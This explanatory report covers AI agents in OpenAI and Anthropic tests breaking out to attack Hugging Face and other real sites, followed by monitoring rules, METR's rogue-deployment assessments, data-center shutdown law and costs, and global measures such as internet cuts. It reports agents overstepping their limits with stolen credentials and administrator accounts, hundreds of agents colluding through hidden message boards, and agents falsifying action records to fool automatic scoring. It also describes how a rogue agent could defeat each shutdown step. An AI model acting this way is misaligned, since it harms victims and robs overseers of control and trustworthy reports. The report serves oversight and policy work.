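The agents then overloaded the shared service until it failed on July 4. The next day, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online on July 6, and the tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, less than 48 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by a new route, and they soon had a new message board.

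People at OpenAI had seen agents breaking the rules about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an alarm had gone off two weeks before it. A better sensor wouldn't have changed the decision on June 27, because the staff already understood much of what was happening but didn't treat it as an emergency. This is easier to criticise afterwards than it was to avoid, since models often cheat on tests and stopping every such test would be expensive. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't realise how significant the message board was, even though another team had seen it in May.

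### Victims and developers each had part of the evidence

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action dates from Monday, July 13. The break-in began on a Saturday, so Hugging Face probably took two or three days to notice it. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

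Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was attacking it. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Other organisations could lose time if they discovered this problem during an emergency and had no suitable model ready.

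On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out because agents were also attacking its internal systems, which set off an alert on July 19. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

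Hugging Face and OpenAI each needed evidence that the other held. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the agents' developer on July 13, OpenAI could have begun stopping the agents about a week earlier.

The organisations that Anthropic's models breached didn't notice the intrusions when they happened, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic found them by searching the records of more than 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic had told Claude, its AI model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that helped run the tests, and it treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

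Anthropic's original search was also incomplete, finding three of at least four incidents. The AI agent that went through the records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while preparing records for METR, the AI testing organisation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. They included a January incident in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task.

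Six independent investigators also found that OpenAI's agents had left each other messages on ten further websites, according to a Reuters report cited by ITPro. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. OpenAI said it was reviewing the most serious activity first, which is reasonable, but a list of known incidents compiled this way will probably keep growing.

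These cases give mixed evidence about how soon people would notice a real escape. On their own systems, the developers had records of what the agents did and could read much of their reasoning. They would have neither if a model ran on a stranger's machine. But they hadn't been monitoring their agents very closely, and a company that has just had such an incident will probably watch more carefully. Well-defended companies might notice an AI's attack within days, as Hugging Face did, while an AI that broke into smaller organisations and did little damage might go unnoticed for months.

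### How long the shutdown took

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the July 19 alert. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI also blocked the test from running.

Finding every running version of the models took longer, even though OpenAI controlled the computers they ran on. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down, and OpenAI had restricted access to the weights. On July 25, it ordered all training and inference related to the main model to stop. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic.

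The attack did not necessarily continue for all ten days. OpenAI had already cut off many of the routes the agents used, and the last version may not have been doing anything harmful. But a company searching its own systems has lists of machines, employees who can inspect them and full authority to turn them off. Responders to an escape scattered across many systems would have much less information, access and authority.

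According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running on a different internal model found credentials and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping one model therefore wouldn't have been enough while the stolen credentials still worked. Responders to a real escape would have to deal with the accounts and access the AI had obtained, as well as its weights.

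### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It used the most capable internal models each company shared. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust.

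METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running against a "high-priority effort by the company to shut it down".

The July incident fits this conclusion, since the agents lost their access once OpenAI made stopping them a priority. But METR's finding applies only after a company has started looking, and OpenAI's longest delay came before that, while staff were treating the agents' behaviour as a problem with a test.

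METR also warned that rogue deployments would probably become substantially more robust in the coming months, and it tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026. In its first assessment, companies could withdraw without anyone being told, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, which rest on unusually deep access, but the four companies that agreed to take part may not be typical of all developers.

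Some of the people who investigated the July attack became more worried. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had worked together on the attack. One of them, Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* in late August that, in her personal view, the most advanced agents would likely be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months.

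The agents had also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Cotra says the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not human investigators, and were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The same techniques could still make it harder for people to find out what happened. Her six-month forecast is a judgement based largely on one incident, but it gives companies a reason not to assume that METR's finding from March will still hold in 2027.

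### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced a new response procedure on August 18. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). The detectors send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

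OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system finds concerning activity. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff. If the staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause after a serious enough alert unless they could show that nothing was wrong. This addresses one of the main failures before the attack, as long as the monitor gives the alert a high enough priority.

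The two 30-minute periods could still add up to an hour. On July 11, agents first obtained secret information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, shared stolen credentials with other agents 26 minutes later, and first ran their own commands on the company's servers at 16:07. Pausing the agents an hour after they first obtained secret information would have been too late to stop them sharing the credentials, but more than ten hours before they ran those commands. An AI that acted faster, or copied itself during that hour, would leave responders with more to clean up.

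The procedure covers trial-and-error training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, OpenAI's newer and more capable model, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. That is a considerable expense, so companies could be tempted to monitor less to stay competitive.

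People still make the final decision to shut a system down. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress on September 2 that its engineers were building automatic shutdown. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and on tools that can stop every run of a given type. Those tools might matter most in a repeat of the July incident, because pausing one agent's run would leave hundreds of others running.

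OpenAI offers automatic stopping for some customers' agents too. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for software developers, explains that the system can block a conversation if the customer's software preserves the context between requests in certain ways. Otherwise, it can only send a warning. The system doesn't cover requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces, although other safety checks apply to them.

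### Whether the monitor would have caught the attack

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. The company had similar monitors at the time but hadn't turned them on for these tests. If the claim is right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack by using its existing tools more widely.

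An alert a little more than a day early might still have come after other damage. Agents first broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, about 44 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. They later used the application to help attack Hugging Face. Staff would have needed an alert almost two days early to have a chance of preventing that break-in.

OpenAI also tested its monitors after it knew what the agents had done. For its review of past activity, it improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, catching the July attack is a weak test, because OpenAI had already improved the system to detect that kind of behaviour.

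A better test would use incidents that the monitor's developers hadn't seen. Independent researchers could lock the monitor's settings, run it on records of those incidents and check when it raised an alert. They should also run it on long stretches of ordinary work to measure how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent sessions a day. If one session in 10,000 causes a false alarm, staff will receive ten false alerts a day. If one in 1,000 does, they will receive 100, or about one every 14 minutes, and may start dismissing alerts without investigating them properly.

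Researchers would also have to test agents that were trying to avoid detection. A model's chain of thought doesn't always reveal its real goals (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their chain of thought. Researchers could test whether this works by asking some agents to conceal what they were doing, and by including falsified records like those investigators found in July.

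The outside investigation of the July attack didn't settle the question. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood says the review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such access would let outsiders check claims like OpenAI's against the original records.

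Even a reliable monitor is useful only if people act on its alerts, so the company should also run unannounced drills and measure the time from the first suspicious act to a complete stop.

The September 20 incident tested the new safeguards two months after OpenAI began strengthening its barriers. An agent in an OpenAI training run still got around internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to a September 2026 report by the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and, by September 25, had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident within five days, compared with ten days between the first breach of Hugging Face and its disclosure in July. Whether the 30-minute rule worked depends on when the monitor first raised an alert that day and how soon afterwards the agent stopped.

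## What it would take and cost to shut down data centers

Shutting down an escaped AI should be easiest when people have noticed it and know which machines it is running on, but they still have to get those machines switched off. Whoever runs the machines might refuse. Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that if that happened in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough.

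The paper's conclusion is about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It says officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. If the company that runs the machines agrees to switch them off, officials don't need a court order or the electric utility's help.

### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

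| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
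| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-center operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

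OpenAI had trouble with the first two steps during the July attack on Hugging Face, because staff underestimated the early warnings and the agents had created administrator accounts. OpenAI could still use the third step, but a developer couldn't rely on it after a real escape, so the fourth step matters most.

Forcibly disconnecting a data center from the network would leave the machines running but stop the AI from attacking anyone outside the building. Investigators could then examine the AI, which is harder after a sudden loss of power. However, a large data center may have connections from many carriers, and the AI could still reach the outside through any one left in place.

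Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the earlier steps could fail and leave the power grid as the only remaining option. The developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to act, the AI might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. These failures could easily happen together, because a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people involved. A single set of falsified records might convince the developer that nothing was wrong, give the data-center operator a reason to refuse, and leave officials arguing about whether there was an emergency.

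### The agent on leased machines

In Colgan and colleagues' example of the mid-sized firm and its cyber agent, the leased machines are in a colocation data center, where many companies keep their machines and share power and cooling.

The first step fails because the agent gives the firm falsified logs. The second fails because the agent has created more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. The third fails because the model's developer has no control over the model under the licence. The agent also disguises the payments it extracts as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending against it.

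The fourth step is more promising. The firm has good reason to cooperate once it understands what its agent has done, since the victims could sue it. If the firm still refuses, the data center's operator could turn off the power to the firm's machines and leave everyone else's running. But an operator that cut off a paying customer by mistake might be sued too. A law protecting operators who act on an official warning would make them less hesitant.

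If the operator also refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. US judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side when waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Getting an order can take as little as a day, but government lawyers first need evidence, a legal claim and the right company to name. The agent's falsified logs would make the evidence harder to collect.

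Suppose the lawyers need two days to prepare the case, the judge takes one, and officers need another half-day to enforce the order. Whether three and a half days is too long depends on whether the agent can move. A model with one terabyte of weights could leave over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, if it had suitable hardware to go to. The possibility that the agent will move first is the main weakness in any plan to cut the power, so Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't move quickly.

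A smaller restriction could protect against some of this while the court decided. If the operator limited the firm's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days. The agent could still send commands, steal passwords, and transfer a much smaller model. But an operator might agree to a speed limit sooner than a shutdown, because a mistaken limit would do less harm.

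### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The agent may be hard to physically locate, for example, and there are several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power could also keep data centers running, as it did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

Data centers are designed so that their customers won't notice a power cut. Batteries take over as soon as the grid fails, and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes two incidents in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In July 2024, a transmission line failed and data centers suddenly stopped drawing about 1.5 gigawatts from the grid. In the summer of 2025, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centers on backup power for several days.

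If officials disconnected a data center from the grid, they would also have to stop its backup generators. An operator willing to do that could switch off the AI's machines instead. If the operator was unwilling, police would have to enter the building or block fuel deliveries. Once inside, they could switch off the AI's machines themselves, so cutting the building's power would add little, and it would also cut off every other company there.

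Existing rules for electricity emergencies deal with power shortages, not escaped AI. The US Energy Department can issue emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, but Spotlight PA (2026) reports that it has generally used them to let power plants run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. PJM, the biggest US grid operator, proposed in August 2026 that data centers use their own generators when electricity runs dangerously short, according to Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy* reports that Texas lawmakers passed a bill in 2025 requiring standards for when utilities must disconnect big users.

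These measures protect homes from blackouts partly by moving data centers onto their own power, which would keep a rogue AI running. The Texas rules could still be useful, because a utility that has agreed procedures for disconnecting a large customer would carry out an order faster than one that has never done it. Lawmakers would have to extend the rules to cover AI emergencies and backup generators.

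Some data centers are also becoming less dependent on the grid. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centers kept growing at the current rate without using more of the grid, up to 58% of their power would have to come from alternative sources. To cut power to a data center that generates its own electricity all year, officials would have to stop its turbines or their gas supply.

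Switching off many sites at once would suddenly leave power plants producing more electricity than anyone was using. After a similar surplus in Virginia, PJM and the local utility had to cut power plants' output to avoid a possible chain of blackouts, according to a Reuters report excerpted by C3, a conservative climate newsletter.

A national shutdown would be far larger. Harvard researchers found that 403 of the largest US data centers used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S*. Their average demand was 9.4 gigawatts, about six times the demand that dropped off the grid in Virginia in July 2024. The country now has more than twice as many such sites. Grid operators could avoid a sudden surplus of power by shutting them down in stages, but this would give an AI at the last sites more time to act.

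### Who could order a shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act is the best-known attempt to give the US government this power. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It would let the secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a company to slow or shut down an AI system.

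The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had happened. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, which include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

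The order would have to be proportionate. A company might first restrict users, disable one ability or reduce the system's compute, and officials could require it to move services to a backup or an earlier version. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill wouldn't give Homeland Security access to anyone's servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, keep the weights and records, and confirm what it had done.

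This would help if a company could stop its AI but didn't want to. It would help much less with the agent on leased machines. The bill covers only companies that operate a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little from the agent to be covered. The developer may earn enough from its other customers, but it can't turn this agent off.

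The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would apply only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. If the number of copies of an escaped AI doubled every two days, one copy would become about 180 in that time.

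Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would take in more each day than the larger fine, so the fine alone might not persuade it to turn the system off. Lawsuits and public anger would add to the pressure, and a company whose AI was attacking people would usually want to stop it anyway.

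Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could act quickly under the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns that companies might meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. Companies could do this with any minimum standard, so his warning is a better argument for careful rules than for no rules. His doubt about speed is harder to answer, because the bill would create a power that nobody has practised using.

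Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. But Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that even who would use a kill switch remains dangerously unclear, as do what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill announced in September, proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. California's governor issued an executive order on AI the same month, but in findings published in late October, Colgan and colleagues still saw no quick, lawful way for state officials to cut the power.

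On November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership. But President Trump could still block it, having said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also reports that he has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

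Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A bill with a Republican co-sponsor could conceivably win that many, but an AI could easily escape before the United States has a law of this kind.

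### What past outages cost

Nobody has measured the cost of shutting down data centers to stop an AI, but accidental outages give some idea of it. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's oldest cloud region, in Virginia, disrupted services for about 15 hours. Snapchat and the payment app Venmo stopped working for many people, and some British bank customers couldn't log in. Parametrix, a company that analyzes cloud outages for insurers, estimated that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million.

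Amazon's cloud business was earning about $15 million an hour worldwide at the time, or $225 million in 15 hours. Customers therefore lost between two and three times as much as Amazon normally earned from the business in that time. The ratio for the services that failed must have been higher, because most of Amazon's other regions kept working.

A short shutdown can also cause days of disruption and large losses. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled flights for five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. A careful data center shutdown wouldn't damage computers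 this way, but operators would still have to restart everything in the right order and check it for surviving copies of the AI.

Losing even one data center can also disrupt many services. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon damaged 96 systems, and officials shut down another 551 as a precaution. People lost access to postal banking and digital identity cards. Two weeks later, officials had restored fewer than a third of the affected systems. The fire also destroyed a storage service that held civil servants' work files and had no outside backup.

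### One facility, one company or a whole country

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what a shutdown would cost:

daily loss = number of chips × rent per chip per hour × 24 × m

Here m is the amount users lose for every dollar they would have paid for computing. The Amazon outage suggests that m is about three, or perhaps ten if the outage affected only a small part of Amazon's business.

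The estimates below assume that every chip is as powerful as an H100, is in use, and rents for $2 an hour. They also assume that nobody has a backup and that only AI chips stop. The facility has 50,000 chips, the company has 2 million, and the United States has 10 million, about two-thirds of the world total that Epoch AI's January 2026 figures suggest.

| What stops | AI chips | Rent per day | Daily loss if m = 3 | Daily loss if m = 10 |
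|---|---|---|---|---|
| One facility | 50,000 | $2.4 million | $7 million | $24 million |
| One company | 2 million | $96 million | $290 million | $960 million |
| All AI data centers in the US | 10 million | $480 million | $1.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

The value of m probably rises with the size of the shutdown. If one facility closes, its customers can often rent chips elsewhere, so their losses might be less than $7 million a day. If every AI data center closes, customers can't do that, and the loss could be more than $4.8 billion.

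At first, people would lose chatbots, coding assistants, translation and automated customer service. Companies that had replaced staff with AI agents would find it hardest to go back to the old way of working. A data center used only to train new models could close for a week with little effect on the public.

The cost rises sharply if a shutdown also stops ordinary computing. Large data centers handle email, photos and streaming as well as AI, according to CBS News. Many also process payments and airline bookings. Lloyd's of London and the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated in 2018 that losing one of the top three cloud companies in the US for three to six days would cost between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. That is about $2.4 billion a day, more than twice the highest estimate for one company in the table. Businesses have moved much more of their work to the cloud since then.

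The loss to the whole country would depend on how much of the economy could continue without data centers. The United States produces about $30 trillion of goods and services a year, or $82 billion a day. It would lose about $8 billion a day for every 10% of output that stopped. These figures don't include the harm to patients when hospitals lose access to their records.

The size of the shutdown therefore matters more than any of the assumptions about rent. Suppose an escaped AI would do $1 billion of damage, and shutting down the facility it was running on for three days would certainly stop it. At $24 million a day, the shutdown would cost $72 million, so it would be worth ordering even if officials thought there was only an 8% chance the danger was real. Shutting down all AI data centers in the country for three days would cost $14.4 billion, far more than the damage the AI would do.

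Finding the AI quickly also saves money. If officials knew only that it was in one of 20 such facilities, closing them all for a day would cost $480 million. If investigators narrowed the list to four, the cost would fall to $96 million. Spending on tracing could therefore pay for itself in a single incident, even if it shortened the shutdown by only a day.

### Whether waiting makes a shutdown more expensive

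Pessimists can argue that the cost of a shutdown will rise every year as people rely more on AI. If it grew by 30% a year, it would almost quadruple in five years, and a government willing to shut down one company's AI in 2026 might refuse in 2031. According to Giella, the outages that hit email, air travel and banking in November 2026 had already made people more worried about this kind of dependence.

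The economy also depends on building data centers. An opinion piece in Heatmap says that data-center investment was responsible for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* warns that widespread bans on new ones could cause many Americans to lose their jobs and some of their retirement savings. But both pieces are about construction, and a three-day shutdown wouldn't cancel a building project unless investors expected governments to repeat it often. That risk could still make a government hesitate.

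The best reply is that people can reduce the losses from a shutdown by preparing backups. If 80% of the work could move to a backup, the cost would fall by 80%, which would offset about six years of growth at 30% a year. A backup might be another company's model, an older version of the same model, or staff who still know how to do the work. The AI Kill Switch Act's provision for moving services to a backup could encourage companies to have one ready.

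If a company that handles 30% of the world's AI work shut down, its competitors would need 43% more capacity to take over its work, and few of them keep that many chips idle. An older version of the rogue model, used as a backup, might share the fault that made it dangerous or run on machines the AI had already compromised. Hospitals and power companies would therefore need priority for whatever safe capacity was left.

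Companies can also lower the cost of a shutdown by stopping only selected agents. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert, quoted by IT Brew, recommends that companies list all their agents, give each its own identity and restrict what it can reach, so that they can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. This works well for agents that a company controls, but it wouldn't help with the agent on leased machines, which had created credentials that nobody had listed. The operator could still cut power to that firm's racks alone.

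Having the operator turn off the right machines is both the cheapest way to shut down an AI and the most likely to work, because backup generators aren't an obstacle and other customers stay connected. Colgan and colleagues' findings are therefore a stronger reason to make operators ready and legally able to act than to expand utilities' ability to cut power. Operators could practise by shutting down one customer's machines at an agreed time, checking that nothing else failed, and measuring how long it took.

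## Worldwide and military measures: cutting the internet, nuclear pulses and counter-AI

Switching off known machines is no longer enough once an AI has spread around the world and can replace the copies it loses. People have proposed measures for this case that would act almost everywhere at once, including shutting down the internet and exploding nuclear weapons in space. Vermeer examined three such proposals for RAND in November 2025 and asked what would have to be true for each to work.

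He chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed officials had already established that the AI was an imminent, catastrophic threat. These limits exclude cutting power to particular data centers, which doesn't reach far enough, and anything that begins with long negotiations. The remaining measures are those a government might consider if it had prepared very little and had no help.

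Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that he took up the subject because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. He considers an extinction-level catastrophe unlikely but thinks loss of control is likely enough that governments should prepare for it.

### Three ways to cut the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, each run by one organisation, such as a phone company, a university or a cloud provider. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, so data can travel between networks that have no direct connection. If a network withdraws its announcements, its machines keep running, but nobody outside the network can reach them. An error in this system took Facebook offline in 2021, according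 to Vox.

A government could try to cause the same failure everywhere. A small group of very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, owns the main long-distance connections. Vermeer thinks that if they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But nobody publishes a full list of these companies, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. If the US government controlled only the American providers, it might manage only to cut the United States off from the rest of the world.

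The domain name system gives the US government more control. The system translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numerical addresses that machines use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the operators run nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world and would have to shut down all of them.

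Even then, the internet would keep working for a while, because other servers save the answers they have recently received. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. In laboratory tests by Air and colleagues, a model took between 30 and 60 minutes to copy itself, so an AI could produce at least 24 generations of copies in that day if it had enough machines to take over. It might not need the lookups anyway, because a program can store numerical addresses and use them instead of names.

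The remaining method is to disconnect cables. Networks meet in more than 1,000 buildings called internet exchange points. More than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the internet traffic between continents. Traffic is very unevenly distributed, so Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. He cites an estimate that in 2016 between 50% and 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia.

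But disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Large companies also have private connections, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchange points. Satellite links would remain too. Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to matter in an emergency.

### What would still get through

A partial shutdown could be useful, depending on what the AI needed to send. Transferring a model with one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second. Cutting the big cables could therefore make a large model around a hundred times slower to copy itself to another continent. But short instructions to existing copies would still arrive almost immediately over the satellite link.

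A shutdown would therefore do more to slow the spread of large models than to stop existing copies from working together. It also wouldn't stop an AI from copying itself within a country whose land cables still worked.

Vermeer points out that these methods could only contain the AI, and that people would then have to organise its eradication without using the internet. Technicians would need to learn which machines to inspect, obtain the right tools and report what they found. Many phone calls now travel over the same networks as internet traffic, so responders would need radios, printed instructions or a separate network set up beforehand. A government that cut the internet without any of these could leave its own responders slower than the AI.

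Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011 was fast but incomplete. During protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's routes disappeared within an hour. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days, and some Egyptians used telephone lines to dial into foreign providers. A worldwide shutdown would be harder, because Egypt had only a few large internet companies, all under one government.

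### What an internet shutdown would cost

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. The estimate covers lost revenue from phone and internet services, but not the losses of other businesses, such as online shops, call centres and tourism companies.

A broader estimate, by the consulting firm Deloitte in 2016, found that a highly connected country would lose an average of $23.6 million a day for every ten million people if its internet were shut down. At that rate, the United States, with about 340 million people, would lose roughly $800 million a day. If every country were that highly connected, the world's 8.2 billion people would lose about $19 billion a day.

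Both results are probably far too low for a worldwide shutdown. Deloitte's figure implies that the United States would lose only 1% of its daily output. If half of the country's output stopped, the loss would be about $41 billion a day.

Estimates for national shutdowns leave out several things that would matter much more in a global one:

- Foreign banks, suppliers and cloud companies keep working when one country goes offline, and a business can move some of its work abroad. If every country went offline, nobody could do this.
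- Most national shutdowns are short or incomplete, so shops and hospitals can get by on stocks that would run out in a longer one.
- People have moved many more payments, medical records and industrial controls online since 2016.
- Lost output doesn't measure deaths. An ambulance that arrives late barely affects a country's economic statistics.

Vermeer expects a global shutdown to cause massive economic harm, though he doesn't estimate the cost. He lists traffic control, public safety, finance and military operations among the functions at risk. If copies of the AI survived and made a second shutdown necessary, officials would have to order it with less food in reserve and less public support.

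### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief and very strong burst of electric and magnetic fields. Wires act as antennas for the pulse, and the voltage surge can damage equipment connected to them. In a 1962 test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. According to Vox, the pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii.

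The pulse has a very fast part, a part similar to lightning and a slower part. Vermeer concentrates on the fast part, because it does the most damage to electronics. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per meter. A wire one centimeter long would therefore pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more. A bigger bomb wouldn't help much, because above a certain size the field stops getting stronger.

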